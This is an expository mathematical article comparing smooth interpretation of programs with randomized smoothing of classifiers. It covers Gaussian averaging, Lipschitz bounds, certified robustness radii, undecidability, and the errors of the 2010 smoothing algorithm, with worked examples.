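# Gaussian smoothing of programs and of classifiers: smooth interpretation compared with randomized smoothing

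## Functions that jump, and two reasons to smooth them

Gaussian smoothing replaces a function by its average over nearby inputs, weighted by a bell curve so that closer inputs count more. Photo editors use it to blur pictures. Two lines of research that developed separately apply it to functions that jump abruptly from one value to another. Smooth interpretation, from programming languages research, approximates a program's average output so that a numerical search can tune the constants in the program. Randomized smoothing, from machine learning, works on classifiers, which are functions that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class. That result provably stays the same for every other input within a certain distance.

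### A program with one branch

A function is continuous at a point if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by keeping the change in its input small enough. Formally, for every tolerance η > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that moving the input from that point by less than δ moves the output by less than η. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) applies this definition from calculus to computer programs, along with a stronger one that limits how much the output can change. A function is K-Lipschitz if changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most K times that amount, and the smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. The exponential function eˣ is continuous everywhere but is not K-Lipschitz for any K, because its slope grows without bound.

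The most basic reason a program can fail to be continuous is that it branches. The smallest example is a program with one branch:

`if x > a then 1 else 0`

When a = 2, an input of 2 gives 0 and an input of 2.0001 gives 1. The outputs still differ by 1 as the second input approaches 2 from above, so the function jumps at 2. It has no Lipschitz constant because the ratio of output change to input change grows without limit. Everywhere else the function is flat. The same line of code is also a classifier with two classes, 1 and 0, and a is its decision boundary, where the answer changes. In both cases, "the original function" means the program or classifier before smoothing.

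A branch produces a jump only when its two sides return different values at the point where the condition flips. In the one-branch program, they return 0 and 1. A program for the absolute value has no jump, because it returns x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, and the two pieces meet at zero. Sorting algorithms make many comparisons, yet Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so if no item in a list changes by more than 1, no item in the sorted list does either. Some programs are continuous in one respect and not in another. When the lengths of the links in a network change a little, the length of the shortest route changes only a little, but the route itself can switch to an entirely different list of stops.

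### Why a search stalls and a classifier is exposed

Suppose an engineer has to choose the threshold a, and knows only that the program should output 1 when x is 5. The error is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not, so any a below 5 is right and any a from 5 upwards is wrong. A search that starts at a = 9 finds an error of 1 there and at both 8 and 10, so the error doesn't show which way to move, and this flatness hinders the search as much as the jump does.

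Exact derivatives do not help, because the derivative of a flat stretch is zero. Sheneman (2026), in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, built a compiler that computes exact gradients through programs with recursion and branches, and it has the same limitation. In a program that returns βx when x is below α and γx otherwise, gradient descent can adjust β and γ through whichever branch runs, but it cannot learn α, which appears only in the condition.

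Nelder–Mead search uses no derivatives, so in principle it works on discontinuous functions. It keeps a small cluster of trial points (a triangle, when there are two unknowns), compares the function's values at those points, and shifts the cluster towards lower values. *Smooth Interpretation* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2010) gives a two-variable program whose output is −2 when x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and 0 otherwise. A search for the lowest output that starts slightly outside the positive quadrant can find 0 at every corner of the triangle and stay where it is. Realistic programs are harder to search because a branch inside a loop can go either way on each pass, so the number of separate regions can grow exponentially with the number of passes. Nelder–Mead search failed even on a thermostat with two unknowns, the temperatures at which the heater switches on and off, where the error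 had plateaus far above its minimum.

Any classifier that gives more than one answer has to change its answer somewhere, so jumps are not in themselves a defect. They are a problem when a boundary runs close to an input whose neighbors should get the same answer. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as a second input within some small distance of the first that the model puts in a different class. With a = 2, the input 2.01 has an adversarial example only 0.01 away. One of the earliest attacks on neural networks aimed to find the smallest change that alters the answer, and a later one, DeepFool, pushes the input across the nearest decision boundary. In a well-known case, a network classified a picture of a panda as a "gibbon" after noise too faint for a person to see was added to it.

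In a high-dimensional space, a boundary can pass very close to a point in a few directions that random noise is unlikely to hit but an attacker can choose deliberately. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, is a point with 150,528 coordinates. The designer of a classifier therefore wants to push boundaries away from the inputs, whereas the engineer with the thermostat wants a slope where there was none.

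### The average under Gaussian noise

Both methods start from the same formula. For an original function f with numerical values, the smoothed function is

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is random noise with one independent component for each coordinate of x. Each component follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the noise level, which the program papers write as β. E stands for the expected value, so g(x) is the average of f(x + ε) over the noise. As an integral, g(x) = ∫ f(y) φ(y; x, σ) dy, where φ(y; x, σ) is the density of the Gaussian centred on x. This integral is the convolution of f with a Gaussian.

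Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama use that formula to define a smoothed program, which perturbs the input, runs the original program on it, and returns the expected output. When they tune a controller, the inputs are the unknown constants, so they add noise to the thermostat's thresholds, and the output is the error to minimise.

Smoothing a classifier takes one more step, because labels such as "panda" and "gibbon" can't be averaged. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from a base classifier f and defines the smoothed classifier as the one that returns the class f is most likely to give to x + ε. This still involves Gaussian averaging, because the probability that f returns a class c for x + ε is the average, under the noise, of the function that equals 1 where f returns c and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed classifier returns the class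 with the largest average.

| | Smoothed program | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original function f | a program that returns numbers | a base classifier that returns a class |
| What the noise perturbs | the constants to tune | the input to classify |
| Definition | E[f(x + ε)] | the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c) |
| Output | a number that varies smoothly with x | a class, which still changes abruptly at a boundary |
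| Purpose | a slope for a search to follow | an answer that holds over a proven distance |

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) distinguishes the soft smoothed classifier, which returns the averages, from the hard smoothed classifier, which returns the class with the highest average. The soft classifier is the counterpart of a smoothed program, while the hard one has jumps again wherever two averages cross.

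The one-branch program is simple enough to smooth by hand. With noise, it returns 1 exactly when x + ε > a, that is, when ε > a − x. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, and because the bell curve is symmetric,

g(x) = P(ε > a − x) = Φ((x − a)/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The graph is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at x = a. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama write it with the error function, as (1 + erf((x − a)/(√2σ)))/2, which is the same thing, and plot it for a = 2 at noise levels 0.5 and 3. The formula gives these values:

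| x | Original function | σ = 0.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99997 | 0.748 |

Smoothing turns the step into a slope no steeper than 1/(σ√(2π)), so the smoothed function has a Lipschitz constant, which the original lacked. More noise spreads the slope over a wider range of x. At x = 0, the slope is about 0.0003 with σ = 0.5, which is almost as useless to a search as a true plateau, and about 0.11 with σ = 3. But more noise also makes the function less accurate. At x = 4, the smoothed function with σ = 3 gives roughly 0.75, while the program gives 1.

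Smoothing gives the engineer's search a direction. With noise of σ = 3 on the threshold, the average error is 0.909 at a = 9 and 0.841 at a = 8, so the search moves down towards the thresholds that work. The same happens with the quadrant program, whose average is −2Φ(x₁/σ)Φ(x₂/σ). At (−0.5, 1) with σ = 1, this is about −0.52 instead of 0, and it falls further as x₁ increases.

When the same program is treated as a classifier, class 1 wins the vote if Φ((x − a)/σ) is above one half, which happens exactly when x > a. The boundary therefore stays at a for any noise level, and an input of 2.01 is as easy to push across it as before. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves every two-class linear classifier unchanged, where linear means that the boundary is a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

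Smoothing can help only where the boundary is more irregular. Suppose the one-branch classifier wrongly answered 0 on a thin strip between 4.00 and 4.01. The input 4.02 would then have an adversarial example 0.01 away. With σ = 0.5, though, noise added to any point in the strip keeps it there less than 1 percent of the time, so class 1 wins the vote there too. The nearest change of answer is then about 2 units from 4.02. Anderson and colleagues describe this effect as smoothing out jagged parts of the decision boundary. The winning class's share of the vote also determines the certified radius, the distance within which the answer provably cannot change.

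### Origins

People worried about jumps in software before either method existed. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The essay on why software is unreliable compares programs with the analog systems of older engineering. Continuous functions describe analog systems, so these systems hold "no hidden surprises", and a small change to an input causes a similarly small change to an output. (Strictly, that is closer to a Lipschitz condition than to continuity.) Software has vastly more states, little repetition among them, and functions that are not continuous, and Parnas did not expect better technology to remove this difference. Many researchers hoped that logic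 could do for software what continuous mathematics does for analog systems, but Parnas noted that this had not yet happened in practice.

DeMillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, replied with a short proof that for any software system that moves between discrete states, there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on every legal state and is no more complex. They concluded that classical analysis can, in principle, be used in software engineering. For example, if x in the one-branch program can only be a whole number and a = 2, a smooth ramp that rises from 0 at x = 2 to 1 at x = 3 matches the program on every input it can receive. This answers Parnas's complaint as literally stated, but the program's behaviour is just as surprising, since the output still goes from 0 to 1 between neighbouring inputs. Foo (1993), in *Comments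 on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, reports a referee's different objection, that software is discontinuous because small changes to the code lead to large changes in behaviour. DeMillo and Lipton answered that this notion was vague, and Foo proposed a more natural measure to replace it.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama begin their 2010 paper by citing Parnas. They credit DeMillo and Lipton's 1991 paper with the earlier idea of modelling software by smooth functions, but note that it identified no application. Their construction comes from image and signal processing, where Gaussian filtering is routinely used to remove noise and sharp edges before a numerical search. It removes the plateaus by changing the program's outputs, which DeMillo and Lipton's function preserves.

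Cohen and colleagues trace randomized smoothing to different earlier work. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence under the name PixelDP, with a guarantee based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a stronger guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise and named the method randomized smoothing.

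Researchers are still extending program smoothing. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) applies smoothing to the automatic computation of derivatives, and Randone, Doz and colleagues (2026), in *DeGAS*, smooth programs that draw random numbers. Neither smooth interpretation nor randomized smoothing can usually compute the average exactly, because a program can take too many paths and nobody has a formula for the share of noisy images that a neural network will classify as a panda. Smooth interpretation therefore approximates the average symbolically, by passing a probability distribution through the code, while randomized smoothing estimates it from random samples.

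## What Gaussian averaging does to a discontinuous function

Symbolic execution and random sampling both approximate the average g(x) = E[f(x + ε)]. Several properties of g follow from the Gaussian's shape alone, so they hold whether f is a thermostat controller or an image classifier. If f is bounded, g is smooth even where f jumps. If the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1, the slope of g can't exceed a limit that depends only on σ. Classifiers always meet this condition because the quantity being averaged is either 0 or 1. Programs can return numbers of any size, and for some programs the limit fails or the average is infinite.

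### The derivative moves onto the noise

It may seem odd that g can have a derivative where f has none. In E[f(x + ε)], x sits inside f, which may have no derivative. But the same average is also a convolution integral. Take a single input first, and write q(s) = e^(−s²/(2σ²))/(σ√(2π)) for the density of the noise and u for the noisy input x + ε. Then

g(x) = ∫ f(u) q(u − x) du.

In this form x appears only in the density. Changing x slides the bell curve along while f stays where it is, and the bell curve has a derivative everywhere. The derivative of q(u − x) with respect to x is q(u − x)·(u − x)/σ², and u − x is just the noise ε. With several inputs, the same steps work for each coordinate in turn, which gives

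∇g(x) = E[f(x + ε) ε]/σ².

The gradient ∇g(x) lists the slope of g along each coordinate. The formula multiplies each output by the noise that produced it, so if f tends to be larger when the noise shifts the input to the right, g rises to the right. The formula uses only the values of f, not its derivative, so one can estimate the gradient by sampling.

Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, give this proof for a family of noise distributions. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, call the Gaussian case Stein's lemma and note that it holds even for a classifier that returns only a class. The divisor depends on how one writes the noise. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) writes it as σε, where ε has standard deviation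 1, so it divides by σ. Petersen and colleagues print a division by σ for noise that already has standard deviation σ, a slip that would make the gradient three times too large at σ = 3.

The one-branch program provides a check, since it returns 1 when ε > a − x. Here g′(x) is the integral of s·q(s) from a − x to infinity, divided by σ². This equals q(a − x), a bell curve centred on the threshold a, and matches the derivative of Φ((x − a)/σ).

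If f is bounded, we can take the derivative inside the integral, because the tails of a bell curve shrink faster than any power of s grows. We can differentiate again for the same reason. The second derivative is E[f(x + ε)(ε² − σ²)]/σ⁴, and each further one multiplies the density by a polynomial of higher degree, so g has derivatives of every order. The only other requirement is that f be measurable, a technical condition that the integral needs to make sense and that ordinary programs and neural networks meet.

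The average of a bounded function is also analytic, which means that it equals a power series near every point. An analytic function that is constant on even one interval is constant everywhere. So unless g is constant, averaging removes both the jumps and the flat stretches that stall a search. The slopes that replace the flat stretches can be extremely small, though. For the one-branch program with a = 2 and σ = 0.5, the slope at x = −2 is about 10⁻¹⁴.

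Gaussian averaging has long been known in mathematics as the Weierstrass transform, the name Salman and colleagues use. It also describes the flow of heat. If f is the temperature along an infinitely long rod, g is the temperature some time later, and a sudden step in temperature becomes a smooth change as soon as heat starts to flow.

Other kinds of noise smooth less thoroughly. If the noise in the one-branch program were uniform between −1 and 1, the average would be a straight ramp from 0 at a − 1 to 1 at a + 1. The ramp is continuous but has no derivative at either end. Petersen and colleagues attribute this to the jumps at the two ends of the uniform density. They prove that, apart from some contrived exceptions, smoothing with a density that has no jumps produces a function with a first derivative, even if the density has a sharp peak like that of the Laplace distribution. With Laplace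 noise, however, the smoothed one-branch program has no second derivative at the threshold.

### The steepest possible slope

Suppose the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1, and let u be any unit vector. The slope of g in the direction of u is E[f(x + ε)(u·ε)]/σ². Here u·ε is the component of the noise along u, a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates x has.

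To make the slope as large as possible, f should be 1 wherever u·ε is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The expected value is then that of the positive half of a bell curve, σ/√(2π), and dividing by σ² gives

slope ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

The change in g between two inputs is its slope added up along the straight line that joins them, so this number is also a Lipschitz constant for g. Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The one-branch program's slope at the threshold is q(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), which equals the bound, so no smaller constant works for every f. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so it is the same for the one-branch program as for a classifier that takes a whole photograph.

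It is hard to find such a constant for a neural network without smoothing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, explains that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has one, with attention layers as an exception. However, ordinary training leaves its value unknown, and multiplying the constants of the separate layers typically gives a large overestimate. With smoothing, σ alone gives a valid bound, without any analysis of f's internals. The bound applies only to the vote shares, so the answer still jumps. Likewise, when Brau and colleagues call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its scores are Lipschitz.

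Some papers give a constant twice as large as the one above. For σ = 1, Salman and colleagues give √(2/π), about 0.80, instead of 0.40. Their proof uses only |f| ≤ 1, which allows f to be −1 wherever the noise points backwards, and the backward half would then add as much to the slope as the forward half. So √(2/π) is exact for outputs between −1 and 1, and correct but loose for outputs between 0 and 1. The same proof gives half the constant if we first subtract one half from f, because every output is then within one half of zero. The subtraction doesn't change the gradient, since the noise has mean zero.

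The looser version still appears in *GREAT Score* (2023), for functions with outputs between 0 and 1. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the smaller constant directly, with a step function as the worst case. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) also obtain the smaller constant in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, but they attribute the improvement to an assumption that the base classifier's scores are Lipschitz. They add that the scores' own Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large and does not enter the bound. The assumption isn't needed, since the argument above works for a step function.

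A known Lipschitz constant for f does help when it is small. If f has Lipschitz constant L and outputs between 0 and 1, Delattre and colleagues show that the slope of g is at most L·erf(1/(2√2·Lσ)), where erf is the error function. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 with slope L attains this bound at its midpoint, where the slope of its average is L times the probability that the noisy input lands on the ramp. At σ = 1/(L√(2π)), smoothing alone would guarantee a constant of L, the same as f's own, but the combined bound is about 0.79L.

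### A tighter bound near 0 and 1

The slope of g only reaches the bound of 0.4/σ where g is one half, and it has to be much smaller where g is close to 0 or 1. A second lemma from Salman and colleagues describes this using Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, for which Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. If the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹(g(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ.

The proof bounds the slope of g at a point x where its value is p, which means that the average of f over the noise is p. Output of f adds more to the slope where u·ε is large than where it is small. The slope is therefore greatest when f is 1 wherever u·ε exceeds some cut-off and 0 everywhere else, with the cut-off chosen to make the average p. Any other f has some output below the cut-off and is missing some above it, and moving output from below to above raises the slope without changing the average. The maximizing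 f is again a step across a flat boundary, but the boundary need not pass through x. It gives g a slope of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ at x, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(g) is the slope of g divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is at most 1/σ.

(If p is exactly 0 or 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is infinite. But that can happen only if f is 0 almost everywhere or 1 almost everywhere, in which case g is constant.)

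For the one-branch program, Φ⁻¹(g(x)) = (x − a)/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ. Its slope therefore equals this bound at every x, whereas the slope of g reaches the first bound only at the threshold, x = a.

The difference matters most for high averages. The table compares the minimum distance x must move before an average that starts at p can fall to one half.

| Average p at x | Largest possible slope at x | Distance by the first bound | Distance by the second bound |
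|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.386/σ | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.9 | 0.175/σ | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 0.027/σ | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 0.003/σ | 1.25σ | 3.09σ |

The first bound never guarantees more than about 1.25σ, however close p comes to 1, while the second has no upper limit. The certified radius of a smoothed classifier is based on the second. Salman and colleagues remark that their two lemmas give the same guarantee when the two leading classes have nearly equal shares of the vote. This is true if the constant in the first lemma is 0.4/σ, but they print twice that value, which would halve the lemma's guarantee.

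Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved the second lemma independently and without derivatives. They were studying saliency maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classification, so their f returns fractions and not just 0 or 1. They replaced each fraction by a biased coin that comes up 1 with that probability, which leaves the average unchanged. They could then apply a result that Cohen and colleagues had proved for functions that return only 0 or 1. For any shift δ of length ‖δ‖, this gives

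Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ).

### When outputs have no limit

If a program's outputs span a range of M instead of 1, dividing them by M reduces the problem to the earlier one, and the Lipschitz constant becomes M/(σ√(2π)). The quadrant program returns either −2 or 0, so its smoothed version has a slope of at most about 0.8/σ. Delattre and colleagues use the same scaling for classifiers and treat the score range as a design choice.

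Many programs have no such M. Consider

`if x₁ > 0 then x₂ else 0`

The noise on x₁ determines the branch, and the noise on x₂ averages out, so the smoothed function is x₂·Φ(x₁/σ). It is infinitely differentiable, like the others, but its slope in the x₁ direction at x₁ = 0 is x₂/(σ√(2π)). With σ = 1, that is about 0.4 when x₂ = 1 and about 400 when x₂ = 1,000. The slope grows in proportion to the height of the jump, which grows with x₂, so no single Lipschitz constant holds on the whole plane.

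Large outputs alone do not cause this. A program that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise also has unbounded outputs, but it is continuous and 1-Lipschitz. Its average is x·Φ(x/σ) + σ·φ(x/σ), which is 1-Lipschitz too. In general, averaging never increases a Lipschitz constant, because if f(x + ε) and f(y + ε) differ by at most K times the distance from x to y for every ε, so do their averages. (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama use this program as an example in 2010 but print the second term with a 2 where √(2π) belongs. At x = 0, that would make the average 0.5σ instead of 0.4σ.)

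In *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly*, the sequel to their 2010 paper, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama prove a weaker guarantee that allows for growing outputs. They bound a program from above and below by simpler programs, each made of a limited number of linear pieces, and smooth those exactly. Using the same gradient formula, they show that the slope of the result grows at most linearly with x, as long as σ stays above some fixed positive value. They want this guarantee because many numerical search methods work best on functions no steeper than a quadratic. They also say that it makes the gradient Lipschitz, which does not follow. For example, the slope of x₂·Φ(x₁/σ) grows only linearly, but the rate at which that slope changes as x₁ varies grows with x₂ without limit.

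Some functions grow so fast that their Gaussian average is infinite. For f(x) = e^(x²), the integral multiplies e^(u²) by a bell curve that falls off like e^(−u²/(2σ²)). The product shrinks only if 1/(2σ²) is greater than 1, so the average is infinite at every x if σ² ≥ 1/2. For smaller σ², the average is finite but steeper than the original function. With σ = 0.5, it is √2·e^(2x²), which is about 10.4 at x = 1, compared with about 2.7 for e^(x²).

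A short loop can grow faster still:

`y := 2; i := 0; while i < x { y := y·y; i := i + 1 }`

At x = 5 this returns 2³², about 4.3 billion, and at x = 10 a number with 309 digits. Gaussian tails shrink too slowly to compensate, so the average is infinite at every noise level. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's definition of a smoothed program requires only that the program terminate on every input, and this one does. Petersen and colleagues note that researchers traditionally assumed bounded outputs, which rules out such cases. A practical remedy is to cap the output at some M, which restores the average and the Lipschitz constant but leaves f flat wherever the cap applies.

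### As the noise shrinks

With less noise, the smoothed function should come closer to the original. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama state a theorem that, as σ goes to zero, the smoothed program approaches the original at all inputs except a set of measure zero. Such a set has no length on a line (a single point, for example) and no area in a plane (a line, for example). The theorem also requires the average to be finite for small σ, and the squaring loop does not meet this condition.

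Where f is continuous, the average approaches f(x) as σ shrinks, because nearly all the noisy inputs end up close to x, where f has nearly the same value. At a jump, noisy inputs fall on both sides however small σ is, so the average may not approach f(x). The smoothed one-branch program equals one half at x = a for every σ, while the original returns 0 there. The quadrant program returns 0 at the corner where x₁ = x₂ = 0, but a quarter of the noisy inputs always land in the quadrant where it returns −2, so its average at the corner is −0.5 for every σ.

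As σ falls, the smoothed one-branch program approaches the original at different rates for different inputs. At a fixed distance from the threshold a, the error quickly becomes negligible. But for any σ, there are inputs just above a where the smoothed function is barely over one half and the original is 1. The steepest slope grows from 0.8 at σ = 0.5 to 80 at σ = 0.005, because a continuous function can approximate a jump only by becoming very steep.

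The limit theorem's exception can erase part of a program completely. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama give the example

`if x = 0 then 1 else 0`

The probability that the noisy input is exactly zero is zero, so the smoothed program returns 0 for every input, however small σ is. Reducing σ does recover a narrow feature that has some width. If the program returned 1 for all x between −0.005 and 0.005, its average at x = 0 would be only 0.008 with σ = 0.5 but above 0.999 with σ = 0.001.

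A function's values at isolated points don't affect its Gaussian average. This can help a classifier, because wrong answers at those points don't change the vote, but it can make a search fail. If a program's error is 0 when a parameter equals exactly 5 and 1 otherwise, the average error is 1 everywhere, and the search has no slope to follow at any σ.

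## How smooth interpretation computes a smoothed program

The one-branch program is easy to average by hand, but no algorithm can find the exact average of every program, so smooth interpretation has to approximate it. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama published two methods. Their 2010 algorithm passes an approximate distribution of noisy inputs through the program and returns a single estimate, with no guaranteed bound on its error. Their 2011 redesign returns an interval that contains the exact average, though the interval can be too wide to be useful.

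### Why the exact average is undecidable

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama say in the sequel that computing the exact Gaussian average of a program is undecidable, but they give no proof. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, prove a similar result for programs that toss coins. For example, a program might toss a fair coin, return 1 on heads, and on tails run another program, Q, before returning 1. Its average output is 1 if Q stops and 1/2 if Q never stops, because the runs that land tails then return nothing and count as 0. Anyone who could always compute the average could therefore solve the halting problem.

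The 2010 definition of a smoothed program excludes programs that may run forever, but a variant of the argument works for programs that always stop. Given an input x, the program rounds |x| down to a whole number n, runs Q for n steps, and returns 0 unless Q stops at exactly the nth step. If Q does stop there, the program returns at least 1/p, where p is the probability that noise around zero produces this n. The smoothed value at x = 0 is then 0 if Q never stops and at least 1 if it does. So even an algorithm that always estimated the smoothed value to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem.

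Kaminski and Katoen also show that averages are easier to bound from below than from above. Outputs in their language are never negative, so an algorithm can run more and more of the possible paths, add up their contributions, and approach the average from below. No algorithm can do the same from above, because a path it hasn't reached yet may add a large amount.

### The case against sampling

In 2010, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected the alternative of running the program on many random noisy inputs and averaging the results, because nobody knew how to choose samples that were sure to include the executions that significantly affect the average. Random testing of software has the same problem. They concluded that sampling would usually be "hopelessly inaccurate".

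A program such as

`if x > 5 then 10000000 else 0`

shows what can go wrong. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the noise carries x past 5 about three times in ten million runs, so the average is about 2.9. But there is a 99.7 percent chance that 10,000 samples will all return 0.

The example depends on a very large output, though. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, an execution with a probability of three in ten million can't change the average by more than that, so sampling can miss it without harm. A classifier's votes always lie in this range, which is why randomized smoothing can rely on sampling. Later work on programs also went back to sampling. The objection to sampling therefore holds for programs whose rare paths have large outputs, but it is too strong in general.

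### Passing a distribution through the code

An ordinary run of a program stores one value for each variable. Symbolic execution stores a description of many possible values and updates it line by line. In smooth interpretation, this description is a probability distribution that starts as a bell curve centred on the input x. If every update were exact, the mean of the output would be the smoothed value g(x).

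Updating the distribution exactly soon becomes unmanageable. For inputs that pass the test x > 0, the Gaussian is cut off at zero. After the assignment x₁ := x₂, the two variables are always equal, so all the probability lies on a single line in the plane. Where two branches meet, the distribution has to combine those from both.

The 2010 algorithm therefore allows only Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves. Each bell curve, or component, has a weight, plus a mean and a standard deviation for every variable. Within a component, the algorithm treats the variables as independent. It starts with one component, which has weight 1, the input as its mean and σ as its standard deviation.

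At a branch, the algorithm copies each component into both sides. It multiplies one copy's weight by the probability that the component satisfies the condition, and the other's by the probability that it doesn't. The means and standard deviations stay the same. For a condition such as x > a, the probability comes from the S-shaped formula for the one-branch program. For two conditions joined by "and", the algorithm multiplies their probabilities, which is correct when the conditions test independent variables but wrong for "x > 0 and x > 1". If x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true probability is 0.16, but the product is 0.08.

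An assignment updates the variable's mean in each component but leaves its standard deviation unchanged. After y := 3·x + 1, for example, the new mean of y is 3 times the mean of x, plus 1. Keeping the old standard deviation can cause errors at the next branch. Suppose the program sets y := 10·x, with x = 0.4 and σ = 1. Then y should have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 10, so it exceeds 5 with probability 0.46. The algorithm keeps the standard deviation at 1 and computes 0.16. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama knew that updating the standard deviations would be more accurate, but wanted to keep the algorithm simple. The later tool in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* updates them using derivatives.

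The algorithm can compute the wrong average for a product even in a program without branches. If x has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of x·x is μ² + σ², but the algorithm returns μ².

Where two branches meet, the algorithm puts their components into one list. It doesn't rescale the weights, so the total weight at any line estimates the probability that the program reaches that line. On each pass through a loop, the weight that fails the loop condition leaves and the rest goes through again. The algorithm stops iterating once the total weight still in the loop falls below 10⁻⁸, on the assumption that further passes would add nothing.

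This is reasonable if the outputs are moderate, but not for the squaring loop, whose average output is infinite. At x = 0 with σ = 1 and noise on x alone, the algorithm would leave the loop after five passes and return a number below 5.

### A worked example

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama work through the program

`if x > 0 then skip else x := 0`

at x = 0.5 with σ = 1. The command `skip` does nothing, so the program returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with a component of weight 1 and mean 0.5. Since x > 0 has probability Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, a component of weight 0.69 enters the first branch and one of weight 0.31 enters the other, both still with mean 0.5. The first branch changes nothing, and the other sets the mean to 0. The estimate is 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.345.

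The exact average is about twice that. To derive the formula given earlier for this program, write s for the noise and q(s) for its density. The program returns x + s when s > −x and 0 otherwise, so

g(x) = ∫ (x + s) q(s) ds, taken from s = −x to infinity.

The x in the bracket contributes x times the probability that s > −x, which is xΦ(x/σ). The s in the bracket contributes the integral of s·q(s) from −x to infinity. As with the slope of the one-branch program, this is σ²q(−x), which equals σφ(x/σ). Together,

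g(x) = xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ).

At x = 0.5 with σ = 1, this is 0.346 + 0.352 = 0.698.

The algorithm computes only xΦ(x/σ). It omits the other term because it changes only the weight at a branch, when the mean should change too. For x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the noisy inputs that pass the test x > 0 have a mean of about 1.01, but the algorithm leaves the mean at 0.5. The table compares the algorithm's result with the exact one at σ = 1.

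| x | Program | 2010 algorithm | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.698 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 2.008 |

For negative x the estimates are negative, although the program never returns a negative number. They also have a minimum near x = −0.75, whereas the exact average always rises with x. A search for the lowest output would settle at that false minimum. This would be harmless here because the program returns 0 for every negative input, but the algorithm does not guarantee that a false minimum will always be a good answer. Far from the branch, as at x = 2, the error is small.

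Leaving the bell curve whole also makes the algorithm count impossible paths when a program tests the same variable repeatedly. Suppose a loop tests x > 0 ten times without changing x. Either all ten tests succeed or none does, so with the curve centered at x = 0 there are two possible paths, each with probability 1/2. The algorithm doesn't remove the negative half of the curve after a successful test, so each new test splits the weight in half again. After ten tests it has 1,024 equally weighted paths, 1,022 of which can't happen.

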